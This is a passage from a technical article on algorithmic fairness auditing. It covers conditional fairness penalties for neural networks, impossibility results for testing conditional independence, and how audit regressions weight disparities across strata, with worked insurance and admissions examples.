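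FairLeap is also faster. FairBiT compares people across all strata, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of people. FairLeap takes roughly that time divided by the number of strata, or a tenth as long for ten equal strata. On the law school data, Ghassemi and colleagues took about two hours to train one model with FairBiT and less than ten minutes with FairLeap, though their FairBiT program was not optimized for speed.

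### Results on four data sets

Ghassemi and colleagues compared the methods on four standard data sets:

| Data set | Records | Prediction | L | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,000, sampled from 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Occupation | Sex |
| Drug | 1,885 | Whether a person has ever used cannabis | Education | Gender |
| Law School | 21,027 | First-year grades | Admission test score, in tenths | Gender |
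| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate of a community | Median income, in tenths | Percentage of residents who are Black |

Every method used the same kind of small neural network, and the results are averages over ten runs. FairBiT and FairLeap were each tested at ten values of λ, and DCFR at eleven. The table below shows each method's lowest disparity among the settings that kept accuracy within 10% of the unpenalized model's. For Adult and Drug, accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Law School, it is the mean squared error, where lower is better. Disparity is the distance that FairBiT penalizes, minus an allowance for the groups' different covariates. The fourth data set needs a different measure.

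| Model | Adult: AUC | Adult: disparity | Drug: AUC | Drug: disparity | Law School: error | Law School: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.83 | 0.080 | 0.85 | 0.082 | 0.76 | 0.047 |
| L only | 0.55 | −0.004 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.003 |
| DCFR | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.73 | 0.059 |
| FairBiT | 0.80 | 0.035 | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| FairLeap | 0.78 | 0.034 | 0.77 | 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.002 |

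The models restricted to L satisfy the strict criterion exactly. Their measured disparities differ slightly from zero because some matches cross strata and the allowance for covariates is imperfect. On Adult and Drug, these models predict little better than chance. The Adult figure may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the network received occupation as a number from 0 to 11 in an arbitrary order, which is hard to learn from. On Law School, the restriction raises the error by only 7%, because the other features add little to the test score.

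Disparity could often be partly reduced with little or no loss of AUC. With a weaker penalty than the one in the table, FairBiT roughly halved the disparity on Adult with no loss of AUC, and cut it by 84% on Drug while AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.84. The evidence is weaker for Adult, where the disparities varied so much from run to run that the ranking of DCFR, FairBiT and FairLeap could easily be due to chance.

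This measure also favors FairBiT, which trains on it. On Law School, FairBiT removed 98% of the disparity by this measure, but only 64% by the average Wasserstein distance within strata. FairLeap removed about 96% by the first measure and over 99% by the second. DCFR did worse than no penalty by the first measure, but it removed about two-thirds of the disparity by the second and had the lowest error. The same model could therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on which measure a developer reported.

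On Communities and Crime, the groups' incomes differ so much that FairBiT's measure is about 2.8 even for a model that uses only L. The average distance within strata is more informative. Without a penalty, it was 3.63, with a mean squared error of 0.02. FairLeap reduced it to 1.72 with the same error to two decimal places, while DCFR reduced it to 1.93 with an error of 0.03. FairBiT reduced it to 0.22 with an error of 0.04. The model that uses only L had the same error as FairBiT and no disparity within strata, so by that point the penalty had no clear advantage over dropping the other features.

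Methods that ignore covariates are a poor substitute. On Drug, Ghassemi and colleagues also penalized the overall distance between the groups' predictions. At an AUC of 0.81, this left a conditional disparity of 0.040, compared with 0.002 for FairBiT. On Adult, making the input features less informative about sex left the disparity between 0.086 and 0.090, no better than the model without a penalty.

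### Newer penalties

Most penalties from 2025 and 2026 do not account for legitimate covariates. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the groups' whole prediction distributions using a different distance measure, which extends to several protected attributes at once. Its penalty targets demographic parity, so a developer would have to apply it stratum by stratum and choose weights, as in FairLeap.

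*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) comes closer. Its penalty is conditional mutual information, which here measures how much the outcome reveals about a person's group once the true result is known, as in equalized odds. If L replaced the true result, the penalty would be zero exactly when the strict criterion holds. The method also allows random predictions, which can satisfy the criterion in cases where no fixed formula based on W can.

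*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) penalizes only differences in average predictions, not differences between whole distributions. This works for protected attributes with many values, such as age, for which comparing full distributions is especially hard.

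## Why the strict criterion cannot be tested without assumptions

To check the strict criterion directly, an auditor has to compare the groups' outcomes in every stratum, and each added covariate multiplies the number of strata. Five covariates with ten levels each make 100,000 strata. An insurer with a million customers then has an average of ten customers per stratum, including one from a minority that makes up 10% of customers. If all strata are equally common and customers fall into them at random, 37% of the strata contain no minority customer and only 26% contain two or more. A sixth covariate with ten levels would reduce the average to one customer per stratum, counting all groups.

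An auditor can learn almost nothing about a distribution from one price. In a stratum with one minority customer and nine others, the minority customer will pay the highest of the ten prices one time in ten by chance. No result from that stratum could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the auditor has to pool evidence across strata.

### How much data many strata require

Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how much data pooling takes when there are two groups and the outcome is yes or no. For each stratum with at least four people, their test estimates the square of

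P(group a, yes) × P(group b, no) − P(group a, no) × P(group b, yes).

This difference is zero exactly when both groups have the same approval rate. Squaring it stops gaps in opposite directions from canceling across strata. The square involves products of four probabilities, so an unbiased estimate needs at least four people from the stratum, and strata with fewer contribute nothing. The test adds up the estimates, giving more weight to larger strata because their estimates are more accurate, and flags the system if the total passes a threshold.

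With k strata, the number of people required is proportional to

max(√k/ε², min(k^(7/8)/ε, k^(6/7)/ε^(8/7))).

Here ε is the size of the violation, measured as the smallest share of all cases that would have to change for the criterion to hold. With that much data the test gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, and any other test this reliable needs at least as much data, up to a constant factor.

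Suppose a lender's approval rate is 20 points lower for a 10% minority in each of the 100,000 strata. Changing the decisions for a fifth of the minority would remove the gap, so ε is at most 0.02. The formula then gives about 1.2 million people, times a constant that Canonne and colleagues do not specify. Ten times as many strata would require about 7.5 times as much data.

These figures are for the worst case, in which violations run in different directions and sit in the rarest strata. A lender that treats the minority worse in every stratum is much easier to detect, because the auditor can average the gaps. A 20-point average gap among 100,000 minority applicants would be unmistakable. Sparse strata mainly prevent an auditor from confirming that no stratum has a disparity.

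### A theorem about continuous covariates

When a covariate is continuous, like exact income, almost every stratum in the data contains only one person, so the auditor has to compare people with similar values instead of identical ones.

A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a system that meets the criterion, and its power is how often it flags one that doesn't. Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when L is continuous, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence has at most 5% power against every distribution that violates it. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and flagging one insurer in 20 at random. The result holds for any sample size, even if all the variables have known upper and lower limits.

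When there are no covariates, an auditor can test demographic parity without such assumptions. The auditor shuffles the group labels among all the customers many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a disparity at least as large as the real one. This test controls the false-alarm rate under any distribution and can still have good power.

### Hiding the price in the decimals

The proof constructs a system that satisfies the criterion but whose data look the same as those of a system that violates it. Suppose L is income, measured to any number of decimal places, and half of an insurer's customers at every income are women. The insurer violates the criterion by charging $600 to 70% of the women and 30% of the men, and $400 to everyone else.

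A second insurer could have identical records except for the twentieth decimal place of income, which is 1 for every customer who pays $600 and 0 for every customer who pays $400. People with exactly the same income then always pay the same price, so the second insurer satisfies the strict criterion. Women pay more on average only because more of them have a 1 in that decimal place. Some men and some women still pay each price, so requiring common support would not rule this case out.

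A test that flags the first insurer more than 5% of the time will also flag the second more than 5% of the time, unless it examines the twentieth decimal. But the second insurer satisfies the criterion, so the test exceeds its guaranteed 5% limit on false positives. A test that does examine that digit would fail in the same way on an insurer that used the twenty-first. Shah and Peters show that, for every test, the information can be hidden somewhere the test doesn't detect it. They also add a little noise to the altered records so that the variables remain continuous.

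Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) give a simpler proof in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*. They show that any continuous distribution with bounded values can be made conditionally independent by moving each person's values an arbitrarily small distance. Every such distribution that violates the criterion is therefore arbitrarily close, in Wasserstein distance, to distributions that satisfy it. Shah and Peters prove that some violating distributions nonetheless differ from every satisfying one by at least 1/24 in the probability of at least one event, but the auditor doesn't know which event to look for.

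An auditor can reasonably assume that no insurer sets prices by the twentieth decimal of income. But this is still an assumption about how outcomes depend on L, and the theorem shows that testing the strict criterion requires some assumption of this kind.

### Which audits the theorem covers

Most audits compare a few groups rather than values of a continuous attribute. Shah and Peters note in their Remark 4 that the proof still works when the attribute records which of two groups a person belongs to. Neykov and colleagues extend the result to cases where the attribute and the outcome are both discrete, so it also covers yes-or-no loan decisions for men and women.

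But this impossibility depends on L being continuous. If L has only two values, the auditor can run an ordinary test in each stratum and combine the results. The same approach works for Berkeley's departments or the bank's three income levels, where each stratum has plenty of people.

Testing becomes gradually harder as L goes from a few large strata to a continuous covariate. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difficulty depends on how often two people in the data share the same value of L. Rounding income to the nearest cent makes it discrete but hardly helps, because exact matches remain rare. With 100,000 equally common strata and only 100 applicants, the chance that at least two applicants share a stratum is about 5%. A test that is valid for every distribution would have almost no power with such data.

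### Why comparing averages does not avoid the problem

The theorem also limits tests of a weaker criterion, which requires only equal average outcomes in every stratum. Every system that meets the strict criterion meets this one too. A test of equal means whose false-alarm rate never exceeds 5% therefore rejects at most 5% of the time for any system that meets the strict criterion. By the theorem, its power is then at most 5% against any system that violates the strict criterion, including every system with unequal conditional means.

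At every income, the first insurer charges women $540 on average and men $460, so its conditional mean gap is $80. The second insurer has no gap at any exact income. An auditor who cannot tell their data apart therefore cannot determine whether the gap is $80 or zero.

The same argument applies to the average of the gaps across strata, since that average is also zero whenever the strict criterion holds. Comparing means instead of distributions makes testing possible only with an added assumption, such as that outcomes change smoothly with L or follow a particular formula, as in a regression. Comparing means can still be more practical because it can require weaker assumptions.

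The strict criterion can also be tested if the auditor knows how the groups' shares vary with L. For example, an auditor who sends a lender fictitious applications and assigns each applicant's sex at random knows that every stratum is half female on average, and can run an exact test by reassigning the labels. But random assignment also removes any association between sex and everything else on the application, so the audit can detect a lender that uses sex itself but not one that uses characteristics correlated with sex.

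### Shuffling outcomes among similar people

If outcomes and group shares change only gradually with L, people with similar values are almost in the same stratum. The local permutation test, which Kim and colleagues analyze, sorts people into bins by L and shuffles their outcomes within each bin. The auditor first chooses a measure of disparity, T, and then calculates

p = (number of shuffles with T at least as large as in the real data) / (total number of shuffles).

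A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce so large a disparity among similar people.

The bins can be as small as two people. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, describe a version that sorts everyone by L, pairs neighbors and places a bet on each pair. Suppose the auditor bets that in each pair of a man and a woman, the woman pays more. If the criterion holds and neighbors are similar enough, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, and the auditor would win at least 62 of 100 bets about 1% of the time.

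What the test can detect depends on the bet. The insurer in the earlier example charges every man $500, half of the women $400 and the other half $600. A bet that the woman pays more than the man would win only half the time and so would not detect the disparity, while a bet that her price is further from $500 would win every time. The auditor must choose the bet without looking at the prices it will be tested on, so some idea of what the disparity looks like is very useful.

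As with income bands, wide bins can make legitimate differences look like disparities, while narrow bins contain fewer people to compare. More data can make false alarms more common, because even slight differences within a bin can be detected in a larger sample. Kim and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate can approach 100% if the bins do not shrink fast enough as the sample grows. One of their remedies is to shuffle within fine bins but measure the disparity in coarser ones.

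For a million people, Kim and colleagues would use roughly 250 bins, ignoring constant factors, to get the best guaranteed power. Each bin would contain about 4,000 people. Chen and colleagues show that using half a million pairs instead loses at most a constant factor of power when the joint distribution of attribute and outcome changes smoothly with L. The people compared within each pair are also much more similar than those within a bin.

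Even with smoothness, testing takes more data than in ordinary statistics. Neykov and colleagues assume a single continuous covariate and limit how fast the distributions can change with it. If the attribute and outcome each have a fixed number of possible values, the smallest violation that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of people. Halving that violation takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. If the attribute and outcome are both continuous, such as a neighborhood's minority percentage and its insurance prices, halving it can take about 11 times as much. With several covariates, close matches are harder to find.

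### The generalized covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test that replaces bins with two predictions. The auditor uses any suitable regression method to predict group membership from L, and again to predict the outcome from L. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men. For each person i, the auditor multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = (Aᵢ − predicted Aᵢ) × (Yᵢ − predicted Yᵢ).

The test statistic is

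T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If the criterion holds and the predictions are good enough, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond about ±1.96 occurs 5% of the time.

For the insurer with the $80 gap, the correct predictions at every income are 0.5 for A and $500 for Y. A woman who pays $600 has errors of +0.5 and +$100, so her R is 50. A man who pays $400 has errors of −0.5 and −$100, so his R is also 50. The other customers have an R of −50. Since R is 50 for 70% of each sex, it averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 46, and 100 customers would give a T of about 4.4. If the twentieth decimal did determine prices, the correct prediction would be each customer's exact price and every R would be zero. The test assumes there is no such pattern for the regression to miss.

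The accuracy requirement is fairly mild. The product of the two mean squared prediction errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. This holds if each root mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/n^(1/4), which means that 16 times as much data should more than halve it. Because only the product matters for this condition, a very good prediction of group membership can make up for a rougher prediction of price.

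Shah and Peters also show how the test fails by simulating data in which A and Y were both continuous and depended on L through the same wavy curve, but were otherwise unrelated. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations, a wavy enough curve pushed the false-alarm rate above 5%, though it took a wavier curve when the sample was larger.

The measure can miss violations even when the predictions are perfect. In a stratum where a share q of the people are women, the average of R is q(1 − q) times the conditional mean gap. Gaps in opposite directions can therefore cancel across strata, and differences between distributions with equal means have no effect on the average, so the insurer that charges men $500 and women $400 or $600 would pass. An auditor can detect more kinds of differences by replacing Y with several functions of it, such as whether the price exceeds each of several cutoffs, and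 using the largest resulting T. The threshold then has to be higher to allow for the number of functions tried, and the auditor has more predictions to get right.

### Kernel tests and car insurance

Kernel tests check for many kinds of difference at once. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two values are, such as 1 for identical incomes and nearly 0 for very different ones. The test removes the parts of the attribute and the outcome that L predicts, then checks whether the remainders are related among people with similar L. With suitable kernels, the quantity it estimates is zero only when the strict criterion holds, so in principle the test can detect gaps that change direction as well as differences in spread.

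Ritov and colleagues applied a kernel test to 98,441 car insurance quotes that the news organization ProPublica had obtained. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean record, so only her zip code varied. A was the percentage of minority residents in the zip code, and L was insurers' liability payments there per insured car. In California, seven of nine insurers failed, each with a p-value below 0.001, while Berkshire Hathaway and Mercury passed with p-values of 0.488 and 0.925. Every insurer tested in Texas and in Illinois outside Chicago failed.

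The result for one insurer, Progressive, depended on the definition of A. Progressive failed in California when A was the exact minority percentage. When A instead divided zip codes into two groups at a cutoff, Progressive passed at 10%, 20% and 30%, failed at 40%, 50% and 60%, passed at 70% and 80%, and failed at 90%. A two-way split ignores any disparity among zip codes on the same side of the cutoff.

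A disparity can be small even when its p-value is tiny. For one company's property damage premiums, Ritov and colleagues estimated that white customers paid $1.54 less than the risk in their zip code predicted and minority customers $1.65 more. That estimate assumes, unrealistically, that the company insured the same number of cars in every zip code. The risk figures were also averages for all drivers, not for drivers like the teacher.

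### False alarms in practice

The p-values also depend on how accurate the kernel test's predictions were. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that prediction errors explain the test's frequent false alarms better than hidden decimals do. They prove that if the auditor knew the correct predictions, a kernel test could guarantee its false-alarm rate and still detect any violation with enough data. When the predictions are estimated, the errors for A and Y can follow similar patterns across L, and the test then reports a disparity that isn't there. If the auditor collects more test data without improving the predictions, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

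In one simulation, the test raised false alarms 21% of the time, compared with the usual target of 5%, when the same covariates drove both the predictions and the dependence the test was meant to detect. The rate was 10% when different covariates drove each.

Tuning the test for power can make this worse. The kernel for L determines how close two people must be to count as similar, and a poor choice can hide a gap that alternates in direction. He and colleagues chose the kernel that seemed most likely to reveal a violation. This increased power, but with only 200 observations to train the predictions, it tended to select kernels that picked up prediction errors. With 1,000 training observations, the false-alarm rate stayed under control for every kernel width they tried.

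*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) adapts the kernel approach to data that arrive over time, as they would for an auditor monitoring a lender. On several simulated and real benchmarks, the method usually had far fewer false alarms than earlier methods, with similar power. Its theoretical control of false alarms covers only a limited monitoring period and still requires sufficiently accurate predictions.

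## From equal distributions to one regression coefficient

Few auditors run tests like these. Most use regression to estimate one average difference, which simplifies the strict criterion in several ways. In the table below, F(y; a, l) is the share of group a in stratum l with outcomes no higher than y, and m(a, l) is the group's average outcome in that stratum. The conditional mean gap between groups a and b is d(l) = m(a, l) − m(b, l).

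| Requirement | Formula | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distributions in every stratum | F(y; a, l) = F(y; b, l) for every y and l | Nothing within the strata compared |
| Equal means in every stratum | d(l) = 0 for every l | Differences in spread or shape |
| Zero average gap across strata | Σ w(l) d(l) = 0, with weights w(l) that add up to 1 | Gaps in opposite directions |
| Zero coefficient in the audit regression | β = 0 in Y = μ + βA + γL + error | Gaps that cancel under the regression's own weights, or that a wrong formula for L hides |
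| Coefficient within a tolerance t | −t ≤ β ≤ t | Any of the above, plus a general gap of up to t |

In the regression, A is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and γL stands for a contribution from each legitimate covariate.

If the distributions are equal in every stratum, the means are too, and the average gap is zero whatever the weights. The regression coefficient may still not be zero, because it also depends on the formula the auditor chooses for L. An insurer can therefore meet the strict criterion exactly and still have a large coefficient.

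### Equal means in every stratum

Some developers deliberately equalize only the means and leave the rest of the distribution unconstrained. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* gives credit scores and salary recommendations as cases where comparable averages may be the only aim. In such cases, forcing the spread and tails to match as well would reduce accuracy for no purpose. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) treats the choice among relaxed versions of demographic parity as a choice between ideas of fairness, not just a numerical convenience.

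Boonen and colleagues define demographic parity as equal average premiums, then state that this makes premiums independent of the protected attribute. But if an insurer charges all men $500, half of women $400 and the other half $600, the averages are equal and premiums still depend on gender. Agarwal and colleagues are more careful, and say that methods that only remove the correlation between predictions and group achieve a more limited form of independence. With two groups and no covariates, zero correlation is equivalent to equal means.

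Equal averages are riskiest when someone later turns the outcome into a decision. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) studied programs that score people and approve everyone who scores above zero. Equal approval rates are hard to impose during training, so some popular methods require equal average scores instead. Suppose everyone in one group scores 1, while a quarter of the other group score 7 and the rest score −1. Both groups average 1, but the program approves all of the first group and only a quarter of the second. The constraint doesn't depend on where the cutoff falls, since adding the same number to every score can change who gets approved but not the difference in averages.

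Lohaus and colleagues trained models with this constraint on 1,000 people from the Adult income data. Tightening the constraint narrowed the gap in approval rates for simpler models but had no effect for complex ones. A complex model can satisfy the constraint by moving the scores of a few people a long way, which barely changes how many people it approves. They therefore keep a convenient penalty during training but set its strength by checking the actual gap in approval rates. They studied demographic parity without covariates, but a model could equalize average scores within a stratum in the same way.

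### Averaging the gaps

Opposite gaps can cancel in an average across strata, as they did at the invented university with its departments of machismatics and social warfare. A measure proposed for European discrimination cases has the same weakness. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, compare a protected group's share of the people a system rejects with its share of the people it accepts. For women in stratum i, the disparity is

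DDᵢ = (women's share of those rejected) − (women's share of those accepted).

AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a documentation page for Amazon's machine learning software, gives the formula for averaging these figures over strata:

CDD = (1/n) Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of people in stratum i and n is the total. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that the system tends to reject women more. (The expression that the page prints for DDᵢ leaves out the protected group if read literally, so anyone programming the measure should use the shares above.)

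Across six Berkeley majors, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted applicants, a disparity of 14 points. When Wachter and colleagues averaged women's shares over majors, they got 40% for the rejected and 42% for the admitted, so the CDD is −2 points. The disparities within majors ranged from −9 points in major A to 4 points in major E.

Larger disparities can cancel completely. Suppose two programs each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. One admits 70 men and 30 women, and the other admits 30 men and 70 women. The disparities are 40 and −40 percentage points, so the CDD is zero.

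The measure also depends on how many women apply. If p is women's share of a stratum's applicants and r is the stratum's overall acceptance rate, some algebra gives

DDᵢ = p(1 − p) × (men's acceptance rate − women's acceptance rate) / (r(1 − r)).

Suppose the program that favors women has 20 female and 180 male applicants, with the same acceptance rates as before. Its disparity shrinks from −40 to −16 points, and the CDD becomes 12 points against women. The two programs are still equal in size, and women's and men's acceptance rates still differ by 40 points in each.

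Wachter and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which finds a disparity if the protected group's share of the rejected exceeds its share of the accepted in any stratum. They warn that an auditor who searches enough strata will find disparities by chance. They advise examining a single stratum only when there was good reason to suspect it beforehand, and otherwise averaging across strata. They prefer reporting the size of the disparity to testing its significance, since a trivial difference becomes significant once a system has affected enough people. They leave it to courts to decide how large a disparity is unlawful.

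### What the coefficient averages

The audit regression also produces an average, but the auditor does not choose the weights. Suppose the regression includes a dummy variable for every stratum, equal to 1 for people in that stratum and 0 for everyone else. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The coefficient on A is then the same as if the auditor had subtracted the stratum average from each person's A and Y, and regressed what remained of Y on what remained of A.

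Take a stratum in which a share p of the people belong to group a. What remains of A is 1 − p for members of group a and −p for members of group b. The average outcome in the stratum is p × m(a) + (1 − p) × m(b), so what remains of Y averages (1 − p)d in group a and −pd in group b. Multiplying the two remainders and averaging over the stratum gives

p × (1 − p) × (1 − p)d + (1 − p) × (−p) × (−pd) = p(1 − p)d.

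The square of what remains of A averages p(1 − p). The coefficient is the sum of the products over all the people, divided by the sum of the squares:

β = Σ n(l) p(l)(1 − p(l)) d(l) / Σ n(l) p(l)(1 − p(l)),

where n(l) is the number of people in stratum l. The economist Joshua Angrist published this formula in 1998. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) proves it along these lines and points out that it is pure arithmetic, which holds however the data arose.

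The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the groups are the same size, 0.09 when one of them makes up 10% of the stratum, and zero when the stratum contains only one group. If outcomes vary equally in every stratum, large and balanced strata give the most accurate estimates of the gap, so these weights give the most precise overall estimate when the gap is the same everywhere. If the gap differs between strata, the regression coefficient depends on the weights.

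Suppose an insurer has two strata with 1,000 customers each. Minority customers pay $40 more than other customers in the first stratum and $40 less in the second. If half of the customers in each stratum belong to the minority, the coefficient is zero. If the minority shares are 50% and 10%, it is

(0.25 × 40 − 0.09 × 40) / (0.25 + 0.09) = 18.8.

The audit now shows minority customers paying about $19 more. If the shares were reversed, it would show them paying $19 less. The insurer's treatment of each stratum is the same in all three cases.

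The same weighting shrank women's lead in the Berkeley regression. Majors A and B received 34% of the applications but only 14% of the regression's weight.

### Whose gap the coefficient describes

With minority shares of 50% and 10%, the insurer's average gap depends on whose strata count:

| Average over | Minority customers pay |
|---|---|
| All customers | the same |
| Minority customers | $27 more |
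| Other customers | $11 less |
| The regression's weights | $19 more |

Each of the first three rows measures something meaningful. The average over minority customers, for example, shows how much more they pay than other customers with the same legitimate covariates. The regression's figure is a weighted average of the second and third rows, and the gap for minority customers gets 79% of the weight even though they make up 30% of the customers.

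Słoczyński (2020), in *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions*, shows that the coefficient generally follows a group's average gap more closely when the group is smaller. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied the pay gap between remote and on-site jobs in 35,618 LinkedIn postings. Only 13% of the postings were remote, but the average gap for remote jobs gets 81% of the weight in the coefficient.

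Słoczyński measured the consequences using the math scores of about 11,800 American kindergartners, 19% of them Black. He controlled for family circumstances such as socioeconomic status and the number of books at home. In the fall, the regression estimated that Black children scored 0.076 standard deviations below white children. The average gap was 0.157 over all the children and 0.051 over Black children. By spring, the regression estimate was 0.166 and the average gap over all the children was 0.235. The choice of measure mattered less in wage data for 2000 to 2017, where the regression estimate never differed from the average gap by more than about 3 percentage points.

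Słoczyński considers the average over the disadvantaged group the most natural figure in many studies. In the United States, the regression often comes close to it, but only because Black Americans are a minority. In a mostly Black school district or in South Africa, the same regression would come closer to the average over white people.

These results do not always require a dummy for every stratum. Słoczyński's earlier paper, *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2018), notes that Angrist's weights also apply when group a's share is linear in the covariates. When it is not, *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) shows that the two groups' averages in a stratum can get different weights. The coefficient is then not an average of gaps, and it can differ from zero even when every gap is zero.

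### How a wrong formula creates a disparity

Suppose an insurer gives each driver a risk score L of 0, 1 or 2 and sets the price, in hundreds of dollars, at L².

| Risk score | Price | Share of group a | Share of group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 10% |

Everyone with the same score pays the same price, so the insurer satisfies the strict criterion. Group a pays 1.8 on average (0.2 + 1.6) and group b pays 1.2 (0.8 + 0.4), but the scores account for all of that difference.

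An auditor regresses price on group and score, with a single coefficient for the score. This assumes that each extra point adds the same amount to the price. Both groups have an average score of 1, so a linear adjustment for score leaves the overall difference in average price, 0.6, as the coefficient on group a. The best-fitting formula is 2 × score − 0.2 for group a and 2 × score − 0.8 for group b. According to the regression, members of group a pay $60 more than members of group b with the same score, but no driver in group a actually pays $60 more than a driver in group b with the same score.

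A straight line fitted to these prices is too low at scores of 0 and 2 and too high at 1. Group a has 80% of its members at the two ends, so the line's errors appear in the regression as an effect of the group. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the $60 estimate. The error can also favor the insurer. If the insurer charged every member of group b an extra $60, the coefficient would be zero.

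Huang and Hooker write that the coefficient in the audit regression directly estimates the conditional mean gap. This is true only if the gap is the same in every stratum and the formula for L is right. Insurers set prices with formulas that have many bends and steps, so an auditor has little reason to expect a straight line to fit.

### Flexible terms and interactions

The simplest repair is a more flexible formula. If the auditor adds the square of the score, or a dummy for each score, the coefficient on group a falls to exactly zero. This change corrects the shape of the formula but not the weights. The regression for the insurer with gaps of $40 and −$40 already had a dummy for each stratum, and its coefficient was still $19.

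To change the weights, the auditor can let the gap vary with L by adding an interaction, which is a product of two variables:

Y = μ + βA + γL + θA(L − L̄) + error.

β estimates the average gap over the group used to compute L̄. In the example with two strata, the estimate is zero if L̄ is the average of L over everyone and $27 if it is the average over minority customers. The interaction coefficient θ shows that the gaps in the two strata differ by $80, so the auditor should report the two gaps separately.

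Interactions cannot replace flexible terms, however. In the squared-score example, adding an interaction fits a separate straight line to each group, and those lines are still 0.6 apart at the average score. An auditor who does not know the pricing formula needs both interactions and flexible terms. With dozens of covariates, the number of possible squares and products becomes unmanageable.

### Double machine learning

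Double machine learning uses prediction software to find the formula. In its simplest form, the auditor divides the data into, say, five parts. For each part, the auditor trains two models on the other four parts, one to predict Y from L and one to predict A from L. The auditor then regresses the errors in predicting Y on the errors in predicting A. The generalized covariance measure multiplies these same two errors together.

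Predicting only for people outside the models' training data prevents overfitting from distorting the estimate. As with the covariance measure, one accurate prediction can make up for a rougher one. In the squared-score example, a good model would predict every price correctly, leaving no errors in Y, so the coefficient would be zero. But this version keeps the p(1 − p) weights, so it would still give $19 for the insurer with two strata.

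An auditor who wants a different average of the conditional gaps needs a different calculation. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) shows that common ways of splitting a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts differ only in how they weight these gaps, and that the calculation has to match the weights. To average over one group, for instance, the auditor should predict outcomes separately for each group instead of for everyone together. In the paper's simulations, mismatched methods gave confidence intervals that narrowed around a slightly wrong value as the data grew, so they contained the true gap less often.

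Some people have no counterparts in the other group, and no choice of software solves this problem. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees that compared workers on the ten characteristics that best explained men's wages. In the private sector, 55% of the women had no comparable man. An auditor can extrapolate from the men in the data, which means guessing what men with those women's characteristics would earn. Or the auditor can drop those women, which has the same effect as assuming there is no unexplained gap in their pay.

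A method based on a 1988 proposal by the economist David Neumark avoids both by giving little weight to strata where one group has few members, but it usually understates the gap. For example, if minority customers make up 50% of one stratum and 10% of another, a $40 surcharge on every minority customer would appear as about $32.

### Regressions on log prices

Auditors often use the logarithm of the price as the outcome. Insurers typically multiply rating factors together, so a disparity is more likely to be a constant percentage than a constant number of dollars. If group a pays 10% more at every level of risk, the dollar gap is $20 on a $200 policy and $100 on a $1,000 policy. The gap in log prices is the same for both, so the coefficient does not depend on how the regression weights the levels of risk.

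The results of a regression on log prices are difficult to convert back to prices because the regression compares average logarithms. The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean (for two prices, the square root of their product), so e^β, where β is the regression coefficient, compares geometric means. Huang and Hooker instead interpret it as the ratio of average prices, and multiply the average premium by e^β − 1 to get a gap in dollars.

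Suppose everyone in group b pays $400 in some stratum, while half of group a pays $200 and the other half $700. Group a pays $450 on average, 12.5% more than group b. But its geometric mean price is √(200 × 700), or about $374, so e^β is about 0.94 and the audit shows group a paying 6% less. If the groups are the same size, the average price is $425, and converting to dollars puts group a $27 below group b, although it actually pays $50 more.

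The geometric mean falls further below the ordinary average as prices become more spread out in percentage terms. The two ratios agree if that spread is the same in both groups. If log prices follow a normal distribution with variances of σ²(a) and σ²(b), the ratio of average prices is

e^(β + (σ²(a) − σ²(b))/2).

Comparing geometric means still gives information about percentage differences, and a few very high prices affect it less than they affect a comparison of averages. But a rule about average premiums requires comparing averages. An auditor can do this using a generalized linear model with a log link, which models the logarithm of the average price instead of the average of the logarithms. In this example, the model's exponentiated coefficient would be 1.125, the true ratio of the averages. This estimate still depends on using the right formula for L.

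### Allowing a tolerance

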